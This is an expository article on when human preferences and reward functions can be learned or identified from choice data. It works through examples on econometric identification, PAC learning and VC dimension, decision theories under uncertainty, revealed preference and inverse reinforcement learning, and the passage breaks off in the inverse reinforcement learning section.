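# Learnability and Identifiability of Human Values from Data

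## What is the difference between learning preferences and identifying them?

Researchers in economics, statistics and machine learning often try to infer what people value from what they do, such as what they buy, which route they take to work, or which of two answers they pick. This can fail because there is too little data, in which case more data of the same kind will help. It can also fail because two different sets of values lead to exactly the same behaviour in every situation on record, in which case no amount of that kind of data will tell them apart. Roughly, a person's values are *learnable* if a finite sample, of a size that can be stated in advance, is enough to get close to them, and *identified* if unlimited data of that kind would determine them.

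The distinction comes from statistics and econometrics. According to *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020), Tjalling Koopmans coined the word "identifiability" in 1949 to separate problems caused by small, variable samples from limits that remain even with infinitely many observations. For the textbook example, *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) credits Philip Wright, who noticed in 1915 that an apparent demand curve for pig iron sloped upwards because it was actually a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand. More sales records of the same kind would have traced the supply curve more finely without revealing the demand curve.

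### Choices, rewards and policies

The simplest data are choices from pairs. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019) describe an experimenter, Alice, who offers a subject, Bob, a series of pairs of alternatives, such as two lotteries, and records which one he chooses from each pair. They assume that a *preference*, a ranking of all the alternatives, underlies Bob's choices. A *utility function* u expresses a ranking in numbers, with u(x) larger than u(y) when x ranks above y. Many utility functions express the same ranking. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 order three meals the same way as scores of 1, 10 and 100.

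Other choices come in sequences, where an early step changes what is possible later. Researchers describe the setting as an *environment*: the states, the available actions, and the probabilities with which actions lead from state to state. For a commuter the states might be places, the actions walking or waiting for a bus, and the bus might be late one day in five. A *policy* π is a rule for which action to take in each state, or with what probability. A *reward function* R gives a number to each state and action, and the agent wants a high total over time, with later rewards usually counting for less:

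J(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s and a are the state and action at each step, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and E is the average over any randomness in the environment. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer a reward function from a policy.

"Value structure" here means whatever lies behind the choices, whether a ranking, a utility or reward function, or a set of weights on different considerations. Evidence for it takes many forms. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off as choices that carry information about a reward function. Inverse reward design treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted.

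### From values to data

Inferring values from choices requires an assumption about how values produce choices, called the *behavioural model*. Mathematically, it maps each value structure v to a probability distribution P_v over the data one might see. In the strictest version, people always take the better option. Chambers et al. also use a much looser version, in which Bob takes the better option with some probability above one half, and Alice need not know that probability.

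Between these lies the *logistic choice rule*:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

The probability that a person picks x over y depends only on the gap in utility between them. With no gap, the probability is 0.5. It is 0.731 with a gap of 1 in favour of x, 0.953 with a gap of 3 in favour of x, and 0.269 with a gap of 1 against x. Economists call this rule the binary logit, and machine-learning researchers, who use it to train language models on people's comparisons, call it the Bradley–Terry model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the two are the same formula.

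The logistic rule also has a version for policies, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists as one of three standard behavioural models. In this model, the person takes action a in state s with probability proportional to e^(βQ(s, a)). Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards, and β measures how reliably the person chooses the better action. With two actions, this is the logistic rule applied to β times the difference in Q.

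### The two definitions

Given a class of value structures, a behavioural model, and the situations in which people choose, the data *identify* the value structure if different value structures v always produce different distributions P_v of the data. Two value structures that produce the same distribution are *observationally equivalent*. Identification does not depend on sample size because it compares whole distributions, which is what one would know after infinitely many observations.

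Taken literally, the definition is too demanding. Add 5 to every utility and no gap changes, so under the logistic rule no choice probability changes either, and nobody would call that a difference in values. The analyst therefore declares beforehand which differences are irrelevant. Writing v ~ v′ for "differ only in irrelevant ways", the condition becomes:

if P_v = P_v′, then v ~ v′.

Which differences count as irrelevant can depend on what the learned rewards are for. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) assumes that each answer from a language model has an average reward and a spread around it. Adding the same constant to every average, or multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number, doesn't change how likely one answer is to be preferred to another. Neither change affects the ranking of answers by average reward, but both matter to someone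 who wants to know whether an answer is good enough in absolute terms. To address this, the paper uses extra data on whether each answer clears two fixed thresholds.

Skalse and Abate argue that whether ambiguity in a reward function matters depends on what the function will be used for. Let f(R) be what the data would reveal about a reward function R in the limit, and g(R) what one wants to compute from it, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless for that purpose if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). For instance, a reward function might contain potential shaping, such as a bonus for entering a state and a matching penalty for leaving it, and the best behaviour would be the same without it. Such ambiguity may not matter much for copying a person's behaviour, but it may matter a great deal for finding out what the person really wants, which is Skalse and Abate's main interest.

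Learnability concerns finite samples. A target is *learnable* if, for any tolerated error ε and tolerated probability of failure δ, there are a procedure and a sample size n(ε, δ) such that n(ε, δ) observations bring the procedure within ε of the target with probability at least 1 − δ, *whichever member of the class is the true one*. Computer scientists call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* (2018) states this definition for preferences, along with the standard test, which is whether the class has a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the largest number of choice questions to which the class can fit every possible pattern of answers. *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories* (Basu and Echenique, 2020) studies it for theories of choice.

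The definition is strong because a single n(ε, δ) must work for the whole class. Consistency, a weaker notion from statistics, requires only that the estimate eventually converge to the truth, and the amount of data this takes may depend on the preference being estimated. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) make the same distinction, comparing the recovery of a utility function to consistency, and guarantees on the size of the error to learnability.

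### An example with two considerations

Suppose a traveller cares about two features of a hotel room, quiet and space, and gives a room the utility

u = w₁ × quiet + w₂ × space.

The traveller chooses by the logistic rule. In every recorded pair of rooms, one room has both one unit more quiet and one unit more space than the other.

With weights (2, 1), the better room has a utility 2 + 1 = 3 higher, and the traveller takes it with probability 0.953. Weights (1, 2) give the same difference and the same probability. So do (3, 0), for a traveller indifferent to space, and (10, −7), for a traveller who dislikes it. The data identify only the sum w₁ + w₂. Econometricians call this perfect collinearity, and Lewbel lists it among the common reasons identification fails.

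Now the traveller reaches a hotel where one room is one unit quieter but one unit smaller than the other. Under weights (2, 1), the quieter room has a lead of 2 − 1 = 1, and the predicted probability of taking it is 0.731. Under (1, 2), its lead is 1 − 2 = −1, and the probability is 0.269. The two hypotheses gave identical predictions for every past choice, but they give different predictions about which room the traveller will probably take here.

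None of this makes the original choices hard to predict. A standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a sample size of

n(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

for estimating the choice probability to within ε. For an error of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of failure that comes to 738 choices, whatever the weights are. A million choices would shrink the error to about 0.0014 and would still leave (2, 1) and (1, 2) exactly level. Yet if those two are the only candidates, eleven choices between a quieter room and a larger one, decided by majority, tell them apart with probability just above 0.95.

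So calling someone's preferences "learnable" means little without specifying what is to be learned. The traveller's next choice between rooms of the familiar kind can be learned from the records, but the choice at the new hotel and the weights can't.

### Four combinations

In the table, learning preferences means predicting more choices of the kind already recorded, while identifying them means determining the underlying value structure.

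| | Value structure identified | Value structure not identified |
|---|---|---|
| **Choices learnable** | Quiet and space vary independently, and the weights have a known ceiling: a finite sample gives both the predictions and the weights. | Quiet and space always move together: good predictions come quickly, and the split between the weights never comes. |
| **Choices not learnable** | Any continuous ranking of the numbers from 0 to 1, with questions about all of them: endless data settle the ranking, but no sample size works for every ranking. | The same rankings, with questions only about numbers below one half: no sample size works there, and the upper half stays open for good. |

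The bottom left cell is probably the least familiar. It is based on an example from *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018). Suppose a person always prefers the larger of two numbers, and Alice assumes only that the person's ranking is continuous, meaning that small changes in the options cannot abruptly reverse a strict preference. She asks about pairs of fractions strictly between 0 and 1, in an order that eventually reaches every pair, and the person may answer that two fractions are tied. The full infinite list of answers determines the whole ranking, including 0 and 1, because there are fractions arbitrarily close to every number.

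But after any finite number of answers, Alice has asked about some smallest fraction, say 0.001. Between 0 and 0.001, a continuous utility function can still rise to any height, so some continuous preference fits every answer so far and ranks 0 strictly above 1. Worse, the paper proves that whatever the person's true preference, Alice can pick a preference at each stage that fits all the answers up to then and still converge on complete indifference between everything.

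No sample size guarantees correct predictions either. A continuous function can take any values at finitely many points, so the answers to n questions place no constraint on the answer about two new numbers. To predict that answer, Alice needs a further assumption about the person, for example that more is never worse.

### Two worlds with the same data

When a value structure is not identified, the harm can be practical as well as theoretical. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) quantifies this harm with the following short argument.

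Let W₀ and W₁ be two possible worlds that produce the same distribution of data, and let the right action be a₀ in W₀ and a₁, a different action, in W₁. Take any procedure that looks at the data and picks an action, perhaps with some randomness of its own. Since the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the procedure's actions. Call that common distribution Q. The procedure is right with probability Q(a₀) in W₀ and with probability Q(a₁) in W₁. These are probabilities of two different actions under one distribution, so

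Q(a₀) + Q(a₁) ≤ 1,

and at least one of them is no more than 1/2. In that world the procedure errs with probability at least 1/2. Tossing a coin between a₀ and a₁ does equally well.

The proof does not depend on the size of the data set. Alpay and Alpay consider an assistant that reads the diary and messages of someone deciding whether to join a religious community. Two versions of this person could have written the same diary but differ in a preference about commitment that neither has yet expressed. Another account of a friendly dinner already described would not help the assistant tell them apart, but a direct and reliable statement from the person could.

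*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) applies the same reasoning to people whose comparisons of answers are used to train language models. Suppose their anonymous votes on a pair of answers split evenly. If each person picks at random, the sensible response is to average out the noise. If half firmly prefer one answer and half the other, it is to tailor the answers to the person. If nobody has a preference and the form forces a choice, it is to ask again. The votes look the same in all three cases, so a procedure that uses only these votes must choose each response with the same probability in every case. Those three probabilities sum to at most 1, so in at least one case the procedure chooses wrongly at least two thirds of the time.

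A prior belief can lower the average error. Someone who thinks W₀ is nine times as likely as W₁ can always take a₀ and expect to be wrong one time in ten. But in W₁ that person is wrong every time. The lower average error comes entirely from a belief that the data could not have supported.

If a target differs between two observationally equivalent worlds, no procedure can get close to it in both with high probability, so it cannot be learned from the data. The top right cell of the table is therefore possible only because what is learned (the choices) differs from what is not identified (the values).

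With a small change, the proof also covers worlds whose data are nearly the same. Let d be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any event in the data. The two probabilities of success now sum to at most 1 + d, so in at least one world the probability of error is at least (1 − d)/2. If the worlds are observationally equivalent, d is zero at every sample size. Otherwise, with independent repeated observations, d approaches 1 as the sample grows, and how quickly it does so limits how soon anyone can tell the worlds apart.

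Learning an identified weight can be very slow. Suppose a traveller cares only about quiet, with a weight of either 20 or 40, and always chooses between two rooms that differ by one unit of quiet. The weight is identified because the two values give different choice probabilities. But a traveller with weight 20 takes the noisier room about twice in a billion choices, and one with weight 40 practically never does, so it is easy to predict that either will take the quieter room. After a million choices, d is at most about 0.002, and any method of telling 20 from 40 errs with probability at least 0.498 in one of the two cases. The same argument applies to 40 and 80, and so on, which is why the top left cell of the table needs a ceiling on the weights.

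### What different fields mean by "identified"

"Identification" has several uses, and they can lead to contradictory statements about the same data. Decision theorists usually use it for the relation between a preference and its numerical representation. They call a model identified if each complete preference corresponds to a single set of parameters, up to some class of harmless transformations. Chambers and colleagues point out in *Preference Identification* that this definition assumes the entire preference is known. In *Recovering utility*, they show that identification in this sense is also not enough in practice, because even when the representation is unique, a sequence of utility functions can fit larger and larger data sets and still converge to the wrong one.

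Econometricians start from what could be learned from the observable population, and Lewbel counts more than two dozen terms built on that idea. Economists also differ among themselves in how they use the word "identification". According to *Integrating Structural and Reduced-Form Methods in Empirical Finance* (2022), researchers who estimate the effect of one variable on another often use it for the assumptions that let them interpret a slope as a causal effect. Those who estimate the parameters of people's behaviour are closer to the older meaning, which is that one set of parameter values fits the data best and nearby values fit noticeably worse.

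In machine learning, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) calls a reward function "partially identifiable" when several reward functions fit equally well even with infinite data. Lewbel's similar term, "partially identified", only requires the data to rule out at least one value, so it includes the case where they rule out all but one. Basse and Bojinov mention a statistician for whom partial identifiability means that the data determine some function of the parameters, as they determine w₁ + w₂ for the traveller.

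In the hotel example, a decision theorist could call the traveller's weights identified because choice probabilities over all conceivable rooms would determine them, while an econometrician with only the original listings would say they are not. From here on, "identified" has the econometrician's sense, meaning that no two value structures under consideration produce the same distribution of the data in question, unless they differ only in ways declared irrelevant. "Partially identified" means that the data narrow the candidates to a set of more than one. Whether values are fully or partially identified depends on the behavioural model and on which choices people face, so the same traveller's weights may be identified in one city but not in another.

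## Which preferences can be learned from a finite number of choices?

In a simple example, a person has an ideal room temperature and, when offered two thermostat settings, always chooses the closer one. A learner watches some of these choices and tries to predict the rest. In PAC learning, each question (here, a pair of settings) is drawn independently from a fixed distribution unknown to the learner. After n answers, the learner settles on a preference. The *error* of this preference is the probability that it predicts the wrong answer to a new question from the same distribution. A class of preferences is learnable only if one sample size works for every preference in the class and every distribution of questions.

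For the thermostat, such a sample size is easy to find. Someone who takes 18 degrees over 22 has an ideal below the midpoint, 20, and someone who takes 22 has an ideal above it, so each answer gives an upper or a lower bound. Let the learner guess any temperature that fits all the bounds. The guess fails only on questions whose midpoints lie between it and the true ideal. Now take the band of temperatures just above the ideal that contains the midpoints of a share ε of all questions. The guess can overshoot this band only if none of the n questions had a midpoint in it, which happens with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, or at most e^(−εn). The same holds for the band just below. The learner therefore fails with probability at most 2e^(−εn), and

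n(ε, δ) = ln(2/δ) / ε

questions are enough. For an error of 5 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, that comes to 74 questions, whether the ideal is 16 degrees or 26.

### Counting patterns of answers

This class is so easy to learn because its VC dimension is low. A single thermostat question can get either answer. Two questions with midpoints 20 and 22 have four conceivable patterns of answers, but one never occurs, because nobody's ideal is both below 20 and above 22. At least one pattern is likewise impossible for any other two questions, so the VC dimension is 1.

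This depends on the assumption that people dislike heat and cold equally. Without it, the preferences are merely *single-peaked*, which means that satisfaction rises up to the ideal and falls beyond it. A person whose ideal temperature is 20 degrees could prefer 19 to 21, 22 to 18, and 17 to 23, and still have single-peaked preferences. Every pattern of choices is possible, however many nested pairs one adds, so the VC dimension is infinite. Basu and Echenique offer single-peaked preferences in general as an example of a finite VC dimension, but they wrongly infer from a choice of the lower option that the peak lies below that option. The choice only shows that the peak lies below the higher option. Their example works if one also assumes that preferences are symmetric around the peak.

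The class of all rational preferences, meaning every complete and transitive ranking, also cannot be learned from a finite number of choices when there are infinitely many alternatives. If each question compares two dishes and no dish appears twice, every possible set of answers fits some ranking, because no chain of comparisons connects one answer to another. With only N dishes, the VC dimension is N − 1, because any N questions about different pairs must contain a loop, and transitivity rules out preferring soup to salad, salad to pasta and pasta to soup.

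No learner can guarantee accurate predictions from a fixed number of choices if the class of preferences has infinite VC dimension. For any n, such a class has 2n questions that it can answer in every pattern. Suppose these questions are equally likely to come up and coin tosses decide the person's answers. After n questions, the learner has seen at most half of them, and its predictions on the rest are right only half the time on average. Its average error is therefore at least one quarter, so the average error must be at least that large for some preference in the class.

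When the VC dimension V is finite, the best possible sample size is of the order of

(V + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

A cruder method, choosing any preference in the class that fits all the answers so far, needs only slightly more data. According to *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, it takes on the order of (V ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε answers. So for a class with a finite VC dimension, fitting past choices is enough to predict most future ones. The method has no such guarantee for the class of all rational rankings.

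Basu and Echenique also relate the VC dimension to whether a subject's answers could refute a theory. In their example, a theorist designs a questionnaire and tells a sceptical journal editor that the subject's answers fit the theory. The editor has no reason to be impressed if the theory could have fitted every possible set of answers. Once the questionnaire has more questions than the VC dimension, at least one set of answers would have refuted the theory.

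### Three theories of choice under uncertainty

Basu and Echenique apply this measure to choices whose payoffs depend on which of several *states* of the world occurs. Their main theories differ in what they assume about a person's beliefs:

- In *expected utility*, the person gives each state a probability and takes the option with the highest average payoff.
- In *Choquet expected utility*, the person gives a weight to every event, meaning every set of states, and the weights of separate events need not add up to the weight of their union.
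- In *max–min expected utility*, the person holds a whole set of probability distributions and judges each option by its lowest average payoff across the set.

Economists developed the second and third theories to accommodate choices like those in a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone might prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, since the first requires black to be less likely than red and the second requires it to be more likely. A max–min chooser who thinks that the probability of black could be anything from 0 to 2/3 would make both choices. At worst, red wins with probability 1/3 and black with probability 0, while "black or yellow" wins with probability 2/3 and "red or yellow"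 with probability 1/3. A Choquet chooser who uses these worst-case probabilities as the events' weights makes the same choices.

The extra flexibility means that more data is needed. The table gives Basu and Echenique's figures for the largest number of choices for which a theory can still fit every pattern of answers.

| Theory | VC dimension with n states | 10 states | 20 states |
|---|---|---|---|
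| Expected utility | grows in proportion to n | 11 choices | 21 choices |
| Choquet expected utility | grows exponentially in n | more than 250 | more than 180,000 |
| Max–min expected utility | infinite from n = 3 | no number is enough | no number is enough |

The gap between the first two rows comes from how freely beliefs can vary. Suppose there are ten states, and for each one an expected-utility chooser is offered either one unit if that state occurs or a tenth of a unit for certain. The person takes the bet if the state's probability is at least one tenth. Every pattern of answers is possible for nine of the states, because the tenth can take up the remaining probability, but the person cannot refuse all ten bets, because ten probabilities that sum to one cannot all be below one tenth. Basu and Echenique put the VC dimension at exactly the number of states, but it is one lower, because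 any ten questions have a similar constraint.

For a Choquet chooser facing ten states, 252 events consist of exactly five states. Suppose we ask, for each of these events, whether the person would accept a bet that wins half a unit if the event occurs and loses half a unit if it does not. The person accepts if the event's weight is at least one half. None of these events contains another, so the theory allows any combination of weights above and below one half, and all 252 answers can vary independently. With twenty states, the same argument applies to the 184,756 events that consist of ten states. These counts are lower bounds on the largest number of questions whose answers can vary independently. Basu and Echenique also give an upper bound of 2ⁿ + 1, which is 1,025 for ten states and about a million for twenty.

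Using these numbers in the formula for the best sample size, with ε and δ both at 0.05, gives about 260 choices for expected utility with ten states, 5,100 for Choquet expected utility with ten states, and 3.7 million for Choquet with twenty, each up to a constant factor. These figures cover only learning the person's beliefs, because Basu and Echenique measure payoffs directly in utility. A learner who also had to find out how much the person values money would need more choices.

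### Identified but not learnable

The infinite VC dimension of the max–min theory has a geometric explanation. With three states, a probability distribution is a point in a triangle, and a max–min chooser's beliefs form a convex region of the triangle, meaning that the region contains the straight line between any two of its points. Suppose the chooser can either take a bet that pays in some states and loses in others, or take nothing. The chooser takes the bet if its average payoff is at least zero under every distribution in the region. The distributions that make the average exactly zero lie on a straight line across the triangle, so the choice depends on whether the whole region is on the favourable side of that line.

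For any n, we can draw a disc inside the triangle and n lines that each slice a thin sliver off a different part of its rim. Removing any selection of these slivers leaves a convex region, which is a possible set of beliefs. A person with these beliefs accepts exactly those options whose slivers were removed, so any pattern of answers to the n options is possible. Basu and Echenique prove the result with an equivalent construction, in which the options lie along a curve. With only two states, the region is an interval with two endpoints, and the VC dimension is 2.

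Yet the complete preference relation determines the belief set. Suppose two people have different belief sets, both convex and including their boundaries. Then one set contains a distribution outside the other, and a straight line separates this distribution from the other set. One person accepts the option that corresponds to this line and the other rejects it, so different belief sets always lead to at least one different choice. Basu and Echenique's proofs match each belief set with exactly one max–min preference. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers and colleagues add that two such people whose preferences are close also have similar belief sets.

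A max–min chooser's beliefs are thus identified but not learnable, which puts them in the bottom left cell of the earlier table. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues study an estimator that picks the preference contradicting the fewest observed choices. Under conditions that max–min preferences satisfy, it still converges to the true preference whatever the VC dimension, even if the person sometimes errs. They use a finite VC dimension to get a rate of convergence that holds for everyone in the class. Without it, the learner will eventually get close to any particular person's beliefs but cannot know in advance how many choices that will take.

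The result also assumes that the learner doesn't know the distribution of the questions. The difficult distributions concentrate on lines that barely graze the disc. If the learner knew that the questions were spread evenly over a bounded range of options, thin slivers would rarely matter. Finitely many polygons would approximate every possible region well enough to answer nearly all questions correctly, and some fixed sample size would be enough. Basu and Echenique conclude that the learner needs this kind of knowledge about how the questions are generated, and that it must be precise.

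The alternative is to assume more about the person. For example, if the belief region is a polygon with at most ten corners, the VC dimension is finite. Limiting the number of parameters is not enough in general, because some models with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension.

### Repairing the example of the numbers from 0 to 1

Chambers and colleagues' example of continuous rankings, introduced above, fails in a similar way and has a well-understood remedy. Bob always prefers the larger of two numbers, and Alice asks about fractions strictly between 0 and 1.

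The complete list of answers is enough because two continuous preferences that agree about all these fractions agree everywhere. Suppose the first ranks x strictly above y. Its utility function takes every value between those of x and y, so there are fractions a and b such that it ranks x above a, a above b and b above y. The second preference also ranks a above b. Fractions close enough to x rank above a under the first preference, and therefore under the second, so by continuity the second ranks x at least as high as a. By the same reasoning, it ranks b at least as high as y. It therefore ranks x strictly above y, as the first does. The same argument applies with the two preferences swapped.

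The argument requires that the set of alternatives have no gaps. In *Preference Identification*, Chambers and colleagues consider a person choosing among the numbers from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3. If the questions leave out the endpoints, even infinitely many answers do not determine whether the person prefers 2 to 1 or likes them equally.

Continuity constrains preferences very little when there are only finitely many answers. The utility function described earlier, which rises sharply below the smallest fraction in the questions and so ranks 0 above 1, is wrong only about a small range of numbers. A worse one agrees with Bob at each number in the questions but swings from the bottom of the utility scale to the top and back between every two neighbours. As the questions fill the interval, every point has numbers of every utility close to it. The fitted preferences can therefore converge to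 complete indifference in the sense of closeness that Chambers and colleagues use, where similar preferences give similar answers to similar questions.

*Monotonicity*, the assumption that more is never worse, rules out these swings. It makes the problem trivial for single numbers, so consider bundles of apples and pears, and suppose that Bob strictly prefers (5, 5) to (3, 4). By continuity, he also prefers any bundle near the first to any bundle near the second. Eventually Alice asks him to choose between two such bundles, say (4.9, 4.9) and (3.1, 4.1), and he takes the first. Every monotone preference that fits this answer must rank any bundle with at least 4.9 of each good above any bundle with at most 3.1 apples and 4.1 pears. His answer therefore settles all these comparisons, including the original one, and no later preference that fits the data can reverse them.

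As a result, Alice can pick any monotone, continuous preference that fits Bob's choices so far, and her picks will converge to his preference, provided that her questions eventually come close to every pair of bundles. They converge even if her theory of Bob is wrong, for example if he discounts the future exponentially and she fits monotone preferences that do not.

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers and colleagues trace this to two more general conditions. First, whenever x is at least as good as y, there must be an alternative close to x that is strictly better than some alternative close to y. Complete indifference violates this condition. Second, the class of preferences must contain the limits of its own sequences, so that fitted preferences cannot converge to a preference outside it. Monotonicity is a convenient way to meet both conditions when everyone agrees on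 what counts as more. It does not help with school choice, for example, because families do not share a ranking of schools.

Even when estimates converge to the true preference, convergence alone does not establish how many choices are enough for a given accuracy. Consider the bundles (1, 9), (2, 8), (3, 7) and so on. Each has less of the first good and more of the second than the next, so monotonicity does not restrict how they are ranked. Finer divisions allow arbitrarily many such bundles, so the VC dimension of monotone preferences over two goods is infinite.

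### From preferences to utilities

Once Alice has a good estimate of Bob's preference, she may want a utility function, for instance to measure how strongly he dislikes risk. Here the choice among functions that fit does matter. Suppose that Bob ranks lotteries over three prizes by expected utility, with utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. He would make exactly the same choices if the utilities were

1, 1 + 0.5/k and 1 + 1/k

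for any positive k. With k = 1000 these are 1, 1.0005 and 1.001. As k grows, each function represents Bob's preference perfectly, but in the limit all three prizes have a utility of 1, and the function represents someone who is indifferent between all lotteries. In *Recovering utility*, Chambers and colleagues construct a sequence like this in which every function has the same overall size, so a common size is not enough to prevent the problem.

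Fixing the scale at two points, with 0 for the worst prize and 1 for the best, does prevent it. For monotone preferences over monetary gambles, they show that utilities on such a scale converge whenever the preferences do. Another solution is to use the *certainty equivalent* of a lottery, the guaranteed amount of money that Bob finds exactly as good as the lottery.

The same paper gives a sample bound for choices with errors, as long as people take the better option with a probability that stays above one half by some fixed margin. It measures the utility of a bundle by the equal amount of every good that the person would find just as good. If multiplying both bundles by the same factor never changes which is better, and V is finite, then with probability at least 1 − δ the largest error in utility is at most

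C × (K√(V/n) + √(2 ln(1/δ)/n))^(1/(2d)),

where d is the number of goods and C and K do not depend on n or on the person's preference. For two goods, this bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/8), so halving it takes 256 times as much data. In the thermostat example, where the target was the next choice and the person made no errors, halving the error took twice as much data. These are guarantees for the worst case, and the estimates may do better in practice, but predicting someone's choices is a much less demanding aim than measuring utility.

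### Purchases

Shoppers reveal their preferences by buying the best bundle they can afford at current prices. Economists have long known how to find a utility function that explains a finite list of purchases, if one exists. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2018; first version 2012) examines how many purchases a learner needs to see to predict later ones. It cites a result by Eyal Beigman and Rakesh Vohra that no finite number is enough if the learner assumes only that more of each good is better. Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, report the same negative result for utilities that are also concave, meaning that extra units add less and less, because these functions can also fit too many patterns of purchases.

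Linear utilities, in which each good has a fixed value per unit, are learnable. Suppose at most one unit of each good is for sale each day. The shopper then buys goods in order of value per euro until the money runs out. If coffee costs €2 and tea €3, and the shopper buys more coffee than tea, a unit of coffee must be worth at least 2/3 as much as a unit of tea. If coffee costs €4 on another day, tea still costs €3, and the shopper buys more tea, coffee is worth at most 4/3 as much as tea. Zadimoghaddam and Roth's algorithm keeps a range like this for every pair of goods and narrows it with each purchase. Its prediction of what the shopper will buy is uncertain only on days when the price ratio of two goods falls inside their range, and such days become rare with more data.

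Such a learner can predict well without finding out the shopper's values. If the price of coffee relative to tea never falls between 2/3 and 4/3, the range never narrows any further. A shopper who values coffee at 0.8 units of tea and one who values it at 1.2 will always make the same choices between coffee and tea, and the learner will predict both shoppers' choices perfectly.

For d goods, with the same number δ for the error and for the probability of failure, Zadimoghaddam and Roth show that

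d² ln(d²/δ) / δ

purchases are enough. That is about 15,200 for ten goods and δ = 0.05. Balcan and colleagues reduced the requirement to the order of d/ε and proved that one cannot do better, leaving aside logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of goods thus doubles the amount of data instead of quadrupling it. Some other kinds of utility are easier still. If a shopper wants goods only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, a single purchase reveals the proportions.

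### Payoffs over time

*Learning Time Dependent Choice* shows how much assuming a specific functional form can reduce the VC dimension. A person chooses between plans that pay various amounts over T periods, and gives later payoffs less weight. If the weights can decline in any way, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. If they follow exponential discounting, so that a delay of t periods multiplies a payoff by δᵗ (δ here is the discount factor, not a probability of failure), the VC dimension grows only logarithmically with T.

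This is because each question becomes a polynomial in δ. The person takes the first plan when the polynomial is at least zero, so as δ varies, the answer can flip only at a root. A polynomial of degree T − 1 has at most T − 1 roots, so n questions have at most n(T − 1) roots and produce at most n(T − 1) + 1 patterns of answers. A VC dimension of n requires 2ⁿ patterns. For daily payoffs over a year, T is 365. Twelve questions then allow up to 4,369 patterns, which is enough for the required 4,096, but thirteen allow at most 4,733 of the required 8,192. The VC dimension is therefore at most 12, compared with at least 364 for unrestricted discounting. The paper finds the same logarithmic growth for two other common models: hyperbolic discounting, where the weight is 1/(1 + αt), and quasi-hyperbolic discounting, where all future payoffs lose an extra fixed share.

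### Where the next question comes from

All the PAC guarantees above measure error on questions from the same distribution as the sample. A predictor with an error of 5 percent may always be wrong about one kind of question that makes up 5 percent of that distribution. If every future question is of that kind, every prediction will be wrong. More generally, if no kind of question becomes more than c times as common, an error of ε grows to at most cε. With ε at 0.05 and c at 10, the error could reach one half, which is no better than tossing a coin. For questions that never came up before, such as the trade-off at the traveller's new hotel, c is infinite, so the guarantee puts no limit on the error.

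Using a learner's predictions can change the distribution it learned from. Zadimoghaddam and Roth describe a market researcher who wants to predict a consumer's purchases to profit from them. If a seller then uses those predictions to set new prices, the next purchase no longer comes from the distribution that produced the data.

A learner who can choose the questions is in a better position. Under exponential discounting, the learner can ask whether the person would rather have half a unit in one period or a whole unit in the next. The answer shows whether the discount factor δ is above or below one half. Each further question can halve the remaining range, so ten questions determine δ to within 0.001, however many periods the plans cover. *Learning Time Dependent Choice* proves that a search of this kind needs on the order of ln(1/ε) questions to find δ to within ε. Because the search finds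 the discount factor itself, the result also applies to plans unlike any in the questions, as long as the person does discount exponentially.

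## What does observed behaviour reveal about a reward function?

Values are harder to infer from sequences of actions than from single choices. When an action changes what is possible later, a person may take it for its immediate reward or for where it leads, and an observer can't tell which from the action alone. Researchers have still inferred preferences from sequences of actions on a large scale. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of drivers' preferences with 360 million parameters, which researchers fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips. The model improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

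We can separate identification from other problems by assuming that an observer knows the environment, the discount factor and the correct behavioural model, and has watched a person long enough to know their policy exactly. (A later section covers wrong behavioural models.) Only the reward function is unknown.

### Optimal behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced inverse reinforcement learning to machine learning in 2000, recognised that a constant reward function fits any behaviour. If the reward is the same for every action in every state, all policies earn the same total, so every policy is optimal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add another uninformative solution for people who have one best action in each state, which is to assign a positive reward to whatever the person did and zero to everything else.

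A small example shows how little optimal behaviour reveals. In state A, a person can "stay" in A or "go" to state B. In B there is nothing left to decide, and the person remains there for good. Call the reward for staying x, the reward for going y, and the reward for each step in B z. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward received at every step forever is worth ten times as much as a single one, because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Staying forever is therefore worth 10x, and going is worth y + 9z. If the person always stays, the observer learns only that

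10x ≥ y + 9z.

This is one inequality in three unknowns. It holds if staying has a reward of 1 and everything else has a reward of 0. It also holds if x = −1, y = −5 and z = −2, which describes a person who dislikes staying but would dislike leaving even more.

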